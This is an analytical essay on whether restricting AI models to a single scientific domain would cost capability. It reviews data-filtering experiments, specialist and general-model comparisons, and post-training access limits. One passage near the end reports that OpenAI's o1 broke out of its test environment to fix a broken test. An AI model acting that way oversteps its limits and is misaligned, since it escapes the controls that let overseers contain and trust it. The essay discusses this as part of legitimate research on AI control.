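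Claude had to choose the tools and read their output during the binder campaign, but here its work is finished once the faster code exists. Anthropic is releasing the code, so a laboratory that allows only specialist systems can run it without using Claude. If the whole $10,000 budget for a binder target were spent on running models, making them four times as fast would cut the cost to $2,500. The laboratory would keep that saving, but it would have to wait for human engineers, or someone else's general-purpose model, to produce the next speedup.

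## Experiments that restrict what a model learns

Comparing finished systems can't show how much a model gains from broad training, because the systems also differ in other ways. A better method is to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation, changing only the text they learn from. Most experiments of this kind remove one small subject from a broad mixture. There is much less evidence about keeping one subject and removing the rest, which is how a science-only model would be trained.

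### Removing knowledge of biological weapons

Researchers have mostly removed subjects for safety, because a model can't pass on dangerous knowledge it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to remove facts related to biological weapons, and tested the models on harmless facts from the same area. Their filter had two stages:

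1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones really covered the subject. A history of the plague, for example, might contain several of the terms and teach nothing dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document. A milder version used the classifier, but only for the last 50 billion tokens, which included more specialised text. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so some of the remaining documents appeared twice in their training data.

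| | No filter | Milder filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, last stage | 0 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Weapons-related facts, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related facts, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

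Random guessing would yield 25% on either test of weapons-related facts. The filtered models scored close to that when they judged each answer without seeing the others, which stops a model from finding clues by comparing answers. Their scores on general tests hardly changed. The milder filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading comprehension test, on which the model gained seven points, so scores probably vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the filter.

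The filtered models lacked facts about the subject but could still reason with them to answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A science model with a search engine might therefore recover some of what it lost through restricted training, but it could also use the search engine to work outside its field.

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They replaced it with other documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models learned from the same number of examples. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 points out of 8.7). Tests of general knowledge, prose, programming and ordinary chemistry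 and biology showed no significant drop. When the filter was too strict, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of text it removed.

Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025) that public experiments like these are rare because they are slow and expensive. The companies that can easily afford them say little about how they train their models.

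### Turning a lower score into extra compute

The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. One way to judge whether that is a lot is to ask how much more computation a developer would need to win the points back. Suppose that, for models of this size, ten times as much training computation adds 15 points. Recovering 1.7 points would then take

10^(1.7/15) ≈ 1.3

times as much computation, or a training run about 30% larger. The 15 points are only an illustration, and the drop itself may be chance, since the milder filter lost just 0.1 points. But a difference that looks negligible on a benchmark can evidently correspond to a substantial amount of compute.

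Researchers usually make this calculation with the loss, the average of −log *p* that training lowers, because it changes more smoothly than exam scores. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained four ordinary models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their losses on each group of subjects:

ℓ = α*C*<sup>−β</sup>

Here ℓ is the loss, *C* is the training computation, and α and β are constants. Suppose β is 0.05 for chemistry. A broadly trained model has a chemistry loss of 3.00, and a restricted model trained with the same computation has a loss of 3.05. The capability cost works out as follows:

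1. The broad model would have reached 3.05 with a smaller training run. Its size, as a fraction of the full run, is (3.00/3.05)<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 0.72.
2. The restriction has therefore cost 28% of the computation, as far as chemistry is concerned.
3. To get back to 3.00, the restricted model needs 1/0.72 = 1.39 times as much computation.

Offsetting a rise of less than 2% in the loss requires a training run 39% larger. If the original run cost $100 million, the restriction costs another $39 million.

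The third step assumes that extra training helps the restricted model as much as it would help the broad one. This is reasonable if the restricted model still has plenty of new chemistry text to learn from. If it has run out, it needs more training than this step implies, and possibly no amount would be enough.

### The effect on neighbouring subjects

Shilov and colleagues used their curves to measure how a model's performance in other sciences changes when it learns no biology. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. One filter removed only those articles. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table shows the change in effective computation, so −7% means that a model trained on unfiltered text would match the filtered one with 7% less computation.

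| Articles removed | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −95% | −7% | +10% |
| Biology and the neighbouring sciences | −96% | −67% | +15% |

Filtering out biology caused a 7% loss in the neighbouring sciences, which a developer could recover with a training run about 8% larger. The filter missed some biology because medical articles also contain it, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would cause a larger loss. Making up the 67% loss would take a training run three times as large, but most of that loss presumably comes from removing the neighbouring sciences' own articles rather than from removing biology.

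The gains in the last column matter just as much for domain restriction. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on culture, geography and history, and got better at them. A science-only model would benefit in the same way, because all its training would be on science. The net reduction in its science ability is therefore what it loses without the other text, minus what it gains from the extra training on science.

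Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep a model from learning medicine without harming its knowledge of biology. If a news story contains one sentence about a disease, a document-level filter has to keep the sentence or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens, so the model could learn from everything in the story except the medical part.

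Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, but did no worse on other subjects. In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, they varied how much text they removed, up to half of all tokens. Stricter filters made the models worse at non-medical text too.

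### Larger models and removable subjects

The drawbacks of restricting what a model learns might change as models grow. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They chose four small subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), each making up about 0.25% of the text. At every size, they trained one model on everything and another on everything except cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

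Their measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to match the filtered model's final loss. If the unfiltered model trains for 100,000 steps and passes that loss at step 65,000, the filtered model's ratio is 0.65. The gap between the two models stayed small at every size on the subjects they kept, but widened as the models grew on the subjects they removed.

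Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because a small model gets better at virology mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement must come from virology papers. If they are right, general text might contribute less to a large science model than to a small one, which would favour restriction. However, this is a conjecture about predicting text, and solving a hard problem may draw on skills that hardly affect the average loss.

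The researchers also developed a method, called GRAM, that avoids training a separate model for every combination of subjects. It adds a small module to the network for each of the four subjects. Virology text always updates the virology module, but in their main experiment it updated the shared part of the network only half the time. Most of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in the module, which the developer could later switch off. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. The versions they tested performed much like models trained on filtered text.

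GRAM also worked better than ordinary filtering when the labelling was flawed. When half the training text had no label, the compute ratio on the subjects to be removed was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A company could use GRAM to give a virology laboratory a version with virology and without cybersecurity. But GRAM removes only small subjects. Every version would still be a general model, because it would contain the large shared part, which was trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers.

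### Why a science-only model could cost much more

Filtering out 1% or even 10% of the text does little harm to a model's general skills, because the model can still learn grammar, arithmetic and how to follow an argument from the rest. This is no longer true when a developer removes nearly all of the text.

Suppose a model's loss on science depends on the amount of general text, *N*, in proportion to *N*<sup>−0.1</sup>. Removing 5% of that text multiplies the loss by 0.95<sup>−0.1</sup>, an increase of 0.5%. Removing nineteen such parts together leaves only 5% of the text and raises the loss by 35%, because 0.05<sup>−0.1</sup> = 1.35. But adding up the results of nineteen experiments that each removed a different part would give an increase of only about 10%. The exponent is invented, but the sum understates the combined effect whenever each additional document helps less than the one before.

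Another limitation of the filtering experiments is that they only show that a model trained without virology can still be good at everything else. A developer of a science-only model needs to know whether a model can learn virology well without training on other subjects.

Another difficulty is finding enough text. Roland and colleagues trained their 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens, of which only 280 million came from scientific papers. Training a model for just as long on those papers alone would mean repeating each one nearly 60 times. Developers can collect far more papers than that, but larger models also need more text. A common rule of thumb, which Shilov and colleagues followed, is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 106 billion tokens of scientific material used to train Meta's Galactica would suit a model with about 5 billion parameters, but Galactica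 had 120 billion.

Artificial exercises could make up some of the shortage, but a general-purpose model produced the ones AlphaProof used, so this approach might still require such a model.

Galactica was close to a science-only model, so its early wins over larger general-purpose models are mildly encouraging for domain restriction. But Meta didn't compare it with a copy trained on ordinary text for the same number of steps, so the results don't show how much the restriction helped or hurt.

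A small experiment by Roland and colleagues suggests what can go wrong when subjects share too little. They tested DEMix, an older design in which each subject has its own module and there is no large shared one. The models had only about 26 million parameters and learned from children's stories, with four story topics standing in for special subjects. On those topics, DEMix had a compute ratio of 0.18, compared with 0.95 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues explain that each module had to relearn the basics of language from a small number of stories. But DEMix also had a ratio of only 0.25 on the main group of 44 topics, which had plenty of stories. Its modules were all the same size, so the one for the main group may have been too small.

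### Changing the share of code and mathematics

A science-only model could still learn from computer code and mathematics, and there is better evidence about those. Suppose a model normally learns from 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. To test the value of code, researchers can replace 20 billion of those tokens with code, or keep all 100 billion and add 20 billion tokens of code. If replacing text makes the model worse at history, the cause may be the missing text rather than the code, and if adding code makes it better at reasoning, the cause may be the longer training.

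*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) used both designs for this reason. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks that require strictly structured answers, but reduced it on some tests of grammar and world knowledge. *To Code, or Not to Code* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) kept the total amount of data fixed and found that code improved reasoning in ordinary language as well as programming.

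Both results are evidence against restricting a model very narrowly. A chemistry model trained without any code, for example, might well be worse at chemistry problems that require several steps of reasoning. But the results aren't evidence against restricting a model to science, mathematics and programming together, which is roughly what Hubinger's STEM AI would learn. They may even slightly support doing so, since ordinary text takes up training budget that could go to code.

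Training on mathematics can also affect a model's other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics, and measured how far their gains carried over to areas such as science, programming and planning. Only some of the models improved in those areas, and much of the difference seems to have come from the training method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually preserved or improved other abilities, while training on worked solutions for the model to imitate often damaged them.

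Practice in one field may make a model more capable in others, which would make it harder to confine a model to mathematics. The result also suggests that many fields share some reasoning skills. If so, a science-only model could perhaps learn them from mathematics, without studying law or history. But these models had all learned from broad text before their mathematical training, so the study can't show whether mathematics alone would have been enough.

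### How far small experiments can be trusted

Among the models in these filtering experiments whose size is public, O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest, using about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for each. Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 took roughly 300 to 3,000 times as many. Drawbacks of filtering that look small at 7 billion parameters could grow or shrink with that much more computation. Even the trend that Roland and colleagues found rests on a single run at each of the two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

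These filtered models were also too small for the tasks that matter most in this debate, such as attempting an olympiad problem or planning a synthesis, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted text or answered multiple-choice questions. A science-only model might predict chemistry papers very well and still be poor at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

Another gap is that none of the filtering experiments used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason. Reinforcement learning could reduce the disadvantage of restricted training, since a model can learn a lot from practising problems with checkable answers. It could also increase the disadvantage, because a science-only model that started out slightly worse might get fewer early successes to build on. Solvent, the small retrosynthesis planner, needed examples from a stronger model to get past that stage.

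Training three models would answer much of this. The first would learn from a broad mixture of data, the second from only science, mathematics and code, and the third from a single science. All three would get the same amount of computation and the same reinforcement learning, and then attempt new problems in that science. The gap between the first and second models' scores would measure how much performance a model loses when its training is restricted to science, mathematics and code. The gap between the second and third would measure how much more it loses when restricted to a single science.

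Training one such model at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $90,000 before reinforcement learning, assuming H100 chips cost $4 an hour and run at 40% of their top speed. At Aguirre's lower estimate for a leading model, it would cost nearly $30 million, which AI companies can afford but few universities can.

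## Why general models caught up, and what follows for restriction

General-purpose models have caught up with specialist systems in some fields but not others. The table lists the main comparisons as of late 2026 and an older one from programming contests.

| Task | Closest specialist | Did the general-purpose model have the field's data? | Did it use specialist tools? | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
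| Olympiad proofs | Huawei's contest agent | probably | no | level, with full marks |
| Putnam problems in Lean | AxiomProver | probably | only Lean, as a checker | level |
| Open problems in mathematics | AxiomProver and other provers | probably | no | general-purpose |
| Programming contests | o1-ioi, a contest-tuned OpenAI model | yes | no | general-purpose |
| Predicting NMR spectra | ChemDraw, MestReNova | probably, from papers | no | general-purpose, but no neural specialist took part |
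| Suggesting single reactions | LocalRetro, RetroKNN | probably, from papers | no | specialist |
| Predicting the next amino acid | ProGen3 | almost certainly | no | general-purpose |
| Ranking mutations | VenusREM | some sequences, no alignments or structures | no | specialist |
| Running a binder campaign | competition entrants | a reading list and a long expert prompt | yes | general-purpose, on four of six targets |
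| Drawing binder shapes | RFdiffusion | unknown | for sequences and screening | specialist, in the laboratory |
| Folding a protein with no template | AlphaFold 3 | yes, from databases | no | specialist |
| Forecasting the weather | DeepMind's FGN | probably very little | no | specialist, though nobody has published a direct test |

General-purpose models mostly do well where the answer is a proof, a program or a string of letters. Specialist systems lead where the answer is a set of positions or a grid of numbers, and where they can use measurements that general-purpose models lack. Five advantages could explain the general-purpose models' gains. It matters which one does, because a developer could give a science-only model some of them but not others.

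### Transfer from broad training

Transfer means learning one subject makes a model better at another. This explanation most weakens the case for restricting training data, because a restricted model has fewer subjects to learn from.

The NMR tests best support the view that general skills helped these models catch up. Claude Opus 4.7 had no fine-tuning specific to chemistry, yet it did better than the standard desktop programs on compounds newer than its training data. In the later test on raw instrument files, Claude Opus 5 had to work out an undocumented file format before it could do any chemistry. A model trained only on chemistry papers would probably have failed at that step.

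But these tests don't isolate transfer, because no result in the table clearly required training on law, history or fiction. Claude may have read thousands of published spectra, but a chemistry model could read those too, and a science-only model could learn to program.

Transfer explains the amino-acid result least well, because GPT and Gemini models are about as broad as Claude but could barely do the task.

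### Practice on tasks a computer can check

Another possibility is that general-purpose models learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that this skill works in many fields. Programming contests are the best evidence. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs for six tasks, and a computer runs each program on hidden tests, for a maximum total score of 600.

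OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a model with extra reinforcement learning on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213, using a procedure its developers had written for generating many programs and choosing which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad et al., 2025) reports that o3, a later general-purpose model, scored 396 on the same problems without that procedure, enough for a gold medal. The paper attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute.

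Contest-specific training is still useful, however. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra without reinforcement learning on code scored 304, and 502 after five rounds of revising its programs. The researchers then built a version specifically for the 2026 IOI, and it scored higher than any human contestant. So o3 probably overtook o1-ioi because it was a stronger model, and a contest-tuned version of o3 might have done even better.

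Mathematics fits this explanation less well because olympiad proofs, as Alexander Wei points out in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, are hard to verify. The explanation can still cover them if "checkable" includes proofs that another model can grade reasonably well.

The amino-acid test is again the worst fit. Tu ran the models with their reasoning at its lowest setting, and Fable 5.2 still predicted the next amino acid better than every open protein language model.

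It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from better inference rather than better recall. When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have failed to retrieve it. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) introduces a way to separate the two and finds that retrieval is the main problem for leading models. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but couldn't recall about a third without extra reasoning. With longer reasoning, they recovered up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly.

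A model that does better at chemistry after thinking for ten minutes may therefore be recalling more chemistry. This could also explain why Fable 5.2 predicted amino acids better on the high reasoning setting in Mungall and Joachimiak's repeat of Tu's test, though nobody has checked.

### Larger budgets

General-purpose models cost far more to train than most specialists, and developers can also let them make many attempts at a problem. The informatics olympiad shows what the attempts alone can do. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

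1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99%

But the contest accepts only 50 submissions per task. If the model submitted 50 of its programs at random, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%

So extra attempts are much more valuable with a good way to choose among them. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from each group in turn. With this method, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. The method needs no further training, so the improvement came from computation and selection.

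Larger budgets poorly explain the results on ranking mutations. The small specialist model ESM-2 ranked them slightly better than Claude Opus 5, which must have cost far more to train. A larger test-time budget also doesn't explain the perfect olympiad scores of 2026, since Claude Opus 5 used a tiny fraction of the tokens that NVIDIA's system did.

### The specialist's own data

Mungall and Joachimiak describe a common assumption in biology that general-purpose models do badly on sequences and that protein language models do badly on tasks that involve reasoning about function. Fable 5.2 disproved the first part, almost certainly by learning from a large collection of protein sequences, and it is the strongest case for the data explanation.

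Open problems in mathematics give the least support to the idea that general models caught up by recalling answers from their training data. No training set contained a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, because nobody had found one. Claude may have learned the necessary techniques from papers, but it had to combine them into something new.

Between these extremes, it can be hard to tell whether a model has learned a pattern or memorized the answer. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) looks for exact published values in the answers of 22 leading models on 12 tests of molecular properties. Suppose a paper gives a compound's solubility as −3.217 on a logarithmic scale. A model that has learned the relevant chemistry might estimate −3.1 or −3.3. A model that answers −3.217 has probably memorized the number. An ordinary accuracy score would rate the memorized answer higher, even though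 that answer doesn't show how well the model would do on a new compound.

This distinction matters for restriction too. A narrow model could learn the same patterns from the same data. If the general-purpose model only remembered published answers, its lead would disappear on new problems, and a restricted laboratory would lose nothing by doing without it.

### Specialist tools

Claude's binder campaign is the clearest case of a general-purpose model relying on specialist systems, which it used for both shapes and ranking. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 achieved its olympiad result without any tools.

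Ordinary tools may not help much with scientific judgement. When Han and colleagues gave 11 models web search, and ten of them a code interpreter, the best score on the team's questions about laboratory evidence rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. They didn't supply specialist scientific software, so the result doesn't show what AlphaFold or an NMR predictor would have added.

Some developers are trying to combine the language model and the specialist tool in one model. *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes Tetra-1, which the startup SimpleX released as a preview in November. When an ordinary language model calls AlphaFold, it gets back a file and may lose much of the atomic detail when it turns the file into words. Tetra-1 can generate protein structures itself, alternating between this and reasoning in words. Users can also request a particular shape by describing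 the protein's function in words, which is useful because many proteins change shape as they work.

SimpleX reports that Tetra-1 beat Claude Opus 5.5, AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, a leading commercial predictor, on unfamiliar structures and complexes of several molecules. This result could be counted as a success for either general-purpose or specialist models, because Tetra-1 reasons in language like a general-purpose model, but its developers built it for biology and gave it an output that general-purpose models lack.

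No single explanation accounts for every result in the table. A restricted developer could also use reinforcement learning and data from the field. Specialist tools are already narrow, and a larger budget mostly takes money. A restriction on training data would permanently remove only the benefit of transfer, and the evidence is weakest for transfer from outside science and programming.

### The Bitter Lesson

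People who expect general-purpose models to win everywhere often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He describes a pattern that has repeated itself several times:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
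2. The system improves at first, which is satisfying.
3. Progress slows, partly because the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computation.
4. A simpler method overtakes it by using much more search or learning.

In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes similar cases in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

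But most of the winning systems Sutton describes were specialists. The 1997 chess machine could only play chess. Sutton uses "general method" to mean a way of using computation that works for many problems, and such a method can produce a very narrow system. FGN is a recent example, since it learns from data, as Sutton would recommend, but only forecasts the weather.

The essay is therefore good evidence against systems like AlphaGeometry, which has a fixed list of geometric rules, but it doesn't tell us much about domain restriction. Applying it to restriction requires a further assumption, that the best way to use a lot of computation is to train one model on everything. That may be true, since broad text is plentiful and many customers can share the cost, but Sutton doesn't argue for it.

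Critics have questioned even the original lesson. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still putting in plenty of their own knowledge, but now by designing the network and preparing its data. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the idea that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected that Sutton said too little about data. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs from the rules, but medical data has to be collected from real patients. Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this holds, and suggests that finding the limit might teach a different bitter lesson.

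The protein results support some of this criticism. AlphaFold's table of amino-acid pairs reflects a human idea about geometry, and coding agents remain far behind AlphaFold on proteins without a template. But general-purpose models also partly answer Welling, because knowledge from the rest of the literature may substitute for some of the missing data where measurements are scarce, as with antibodies.

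### The argument against cheap restriction

The case that restriction would be expensive can be put as follows:

1. In some important fields, general-purpose models match or beat the best specialist systems.
2. A substantial part of their performance comes from training outside the field.
3. A developer who trained only on the field couldn't make up for that part at a similar budget, even with more of the field's data or more reinforcement learning.
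4. Other important fields will go the same way.
5. Restricting AI systems to single fields would therefore sacrifice a lot of capability.

The first premise is well supported for mathematics but less so for chemistry, where Anthropic's NMR test included no purpose-built neural network. The fourth premise is a forecast, and weather is the most likely exception.

The second premise is the weakest, because the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The winning models are broad, but they also have other advantages, and nobody has yet compared one with a science-only model of the same size on serious research problems. The third premise also lacks such a comparison.

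Both premises are more plausible for a model that learns only chemistry than for one that learns all of science, mathematics and code.

An economic version of the argument does not need the second and third premises. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train and its developer can sell it in 20 equally large markets. The developer then has to recover $50 million from each. A developer whose model is restricted to one market has to recover the whole $1 billion there or train a smaller model. Restricted models would therefore be worse in practice even if breadth did nothing to improve a model's skill.

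This argument seems stronger than the one from transfer, but it supports a different conclusion, that companies left to themselves would probably underfund narrow models. A government that thought general systems were dangerous could cover the shortfall, and the cost might be reasonable if the alternative were a catastrophe.

### Were the specialists outspent?

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark made their proposals before the 2026 results, so they don't address those results. A defender of the proposals could first point out that few of the comparisons between specialist and general-purpose models were fair. Open protein language models come from groups with modest budgets, and most of the tuned science models started from old or small general-purpose ones. The specialists might have won if their developers had had as much money and talent.

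This reply is a good defence of the claim as defined, which compares systems with similar budgets. Nobody knows how well a protein-only model would do at the scale of Fable 5.2. FGN also shows that specialist systems don't always need a large budget.

But the spending gap could well persist if the best people move to general-purpose laboratories. Google DeepMind has dissolved its AlphaFold team, Randolph reported in August 2026 in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Other team members moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company.

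This does not show that specialist systems were defeated. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, before general-purpose models showed much skill with proteins. John Moult, a co-founder of the CASP contest, thinks the company had chosen a problem on which it could clearly demonstrate success, finished what it set out to do, and then wanted another problem. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold's work.

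Moult adds that many related problems remain open, such as predicting how a protein switches between shapes. It will be a better test to see whether specialist or general-purpose systems solve those problems than whether one company keeps a team together. If specialist systems fall behind only because nobody pays for them, that doesn't show that narrow training fails. The remedy is funding, which makes restriction more expensive for taxpayers.

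### Do general-purpose models depend on specialists?

Some of the most impressive results used specialist systems, so it could be argued that those systems deserve the credit. Horsman makes this argument about Claude's binders and predicts that no single model will dominate biology. He thinks biology is too varied for that, and that specialist tools will keep their lead, often because companies train them on private data. He expects research to combine scientists, general-purpose models, specialist models and laboratory experiments.

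OpenAI took nearly the opposite position three months later, in a preprint with the subtitle "Beyond Specialized Models". But GPT-6.2's binders still depended on specialist models for their sequences and screening, which fits Horsman's view better than it fits the subtitle. His view doesn't apply to mathematics, where the leading models no longer need a specialist system.

Even in biology, the reply leaves out the value of the agent that runs the tools. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems that only give answers will lose out to systems that act. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the rest becomes instantaneous, the whole process can speed up by at most

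1/*h*

If a human supervisor takes up half the time in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. Competition will therefore push companies to remove the supervisor.

This pressure to use general agents should be weaker in experimental science than in mathematics, at least until robots speed up the experiments. Suppose a protein binder project takes 30 days: five for an expert's decisions, two for computation, and 23 for making and testing the proteins. An agent that made the decisions instantly would cut the project to 25 days, making it only 1.2 times as fast. A mathematician has no laboratory to wait for, so an agent can save a far larger share of the time.

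Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which outside programs to use. It can also decline to act, so it should always be able to do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

Breadth doesn't guarantee that a general-purpose model will do at least as well as the specialist tools it can run. A model that can run AlphaFold can pass on its answer unchanged, but it can also change the answer for the worse, and running the extra model adds cost. In the binder campaign, Claude's final ranking was slightly less accurate than the specialists' score it was mostly based on.

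Gwern's argument is about agency, and a system can be an agent without being broad. AlphaZero chooses its own practice games but can only play board games. Breadth doesn't require much agency either. Much of a general-purpose model's knowledge comes from predicting a fixed set of text, and Fable 5.2 apparently became good at protein sequences that way. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Tegmark's and Aguirre's hope that people will stay in charge of the tools than to restricting models by subject.

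*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more like agents, whether or not developers want this. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, a science-only model trained on long research projects could become a capable agent too. Restricting the model to science would remove some dangerous knowledge, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model stays a passive tool.

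### Restricting a model after training

In the last reply, the defender gives up on restricting the training data. Developers could instead train a broad model, keep whatever breadth contributes, and then limit what the model may answer or who may use it.

Companies already do this in reverse, by closing off a few dangerous subjects. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the company can reserve the most sensitive abilities in biology and cybersecurity for trusted users while the public uses the rest. Serious harm takes a series of successful steps, so OpenAI has placed safeguards at several points along the way and also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. As with GPT-Rosalind, such limits take almost no capability away from approved users.

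A developer can also turn a broad model into a much narrower one. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a protein-design model that OpenAI built with a company working on ageing. OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it mostly on protein sequences, with added information about their evolution and function. The model accepted prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, which OpenAI called unprecedented for a protein model. An organisation that used only GPT-4b micro would have a narrow system that still had any benefits of starting from a general model.

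This is probably the best of the three replies in defence of the view that restriction would sacrifice little, but it requires somebody to build the general model first. Whether that matters depends on the danger. A limit on outputs or access directly addresses the risk that a member of the public will ask for help with a biological weapon, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights. But the limit comes too late if the worry is that people will lose control of a very capable general system, because the developer is already running that system in its own data centres.

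Aguirre and Tegmark mainly worry about loss of control, so this reply does little to address their concern. A government could in principle let one closely supervised laboratory build a general model, produce narrow models from it and then delete the original. The narrow models would keep working, but each time people wanted better ones, the laboratory might have to build another general model, probably one more capable than the last.
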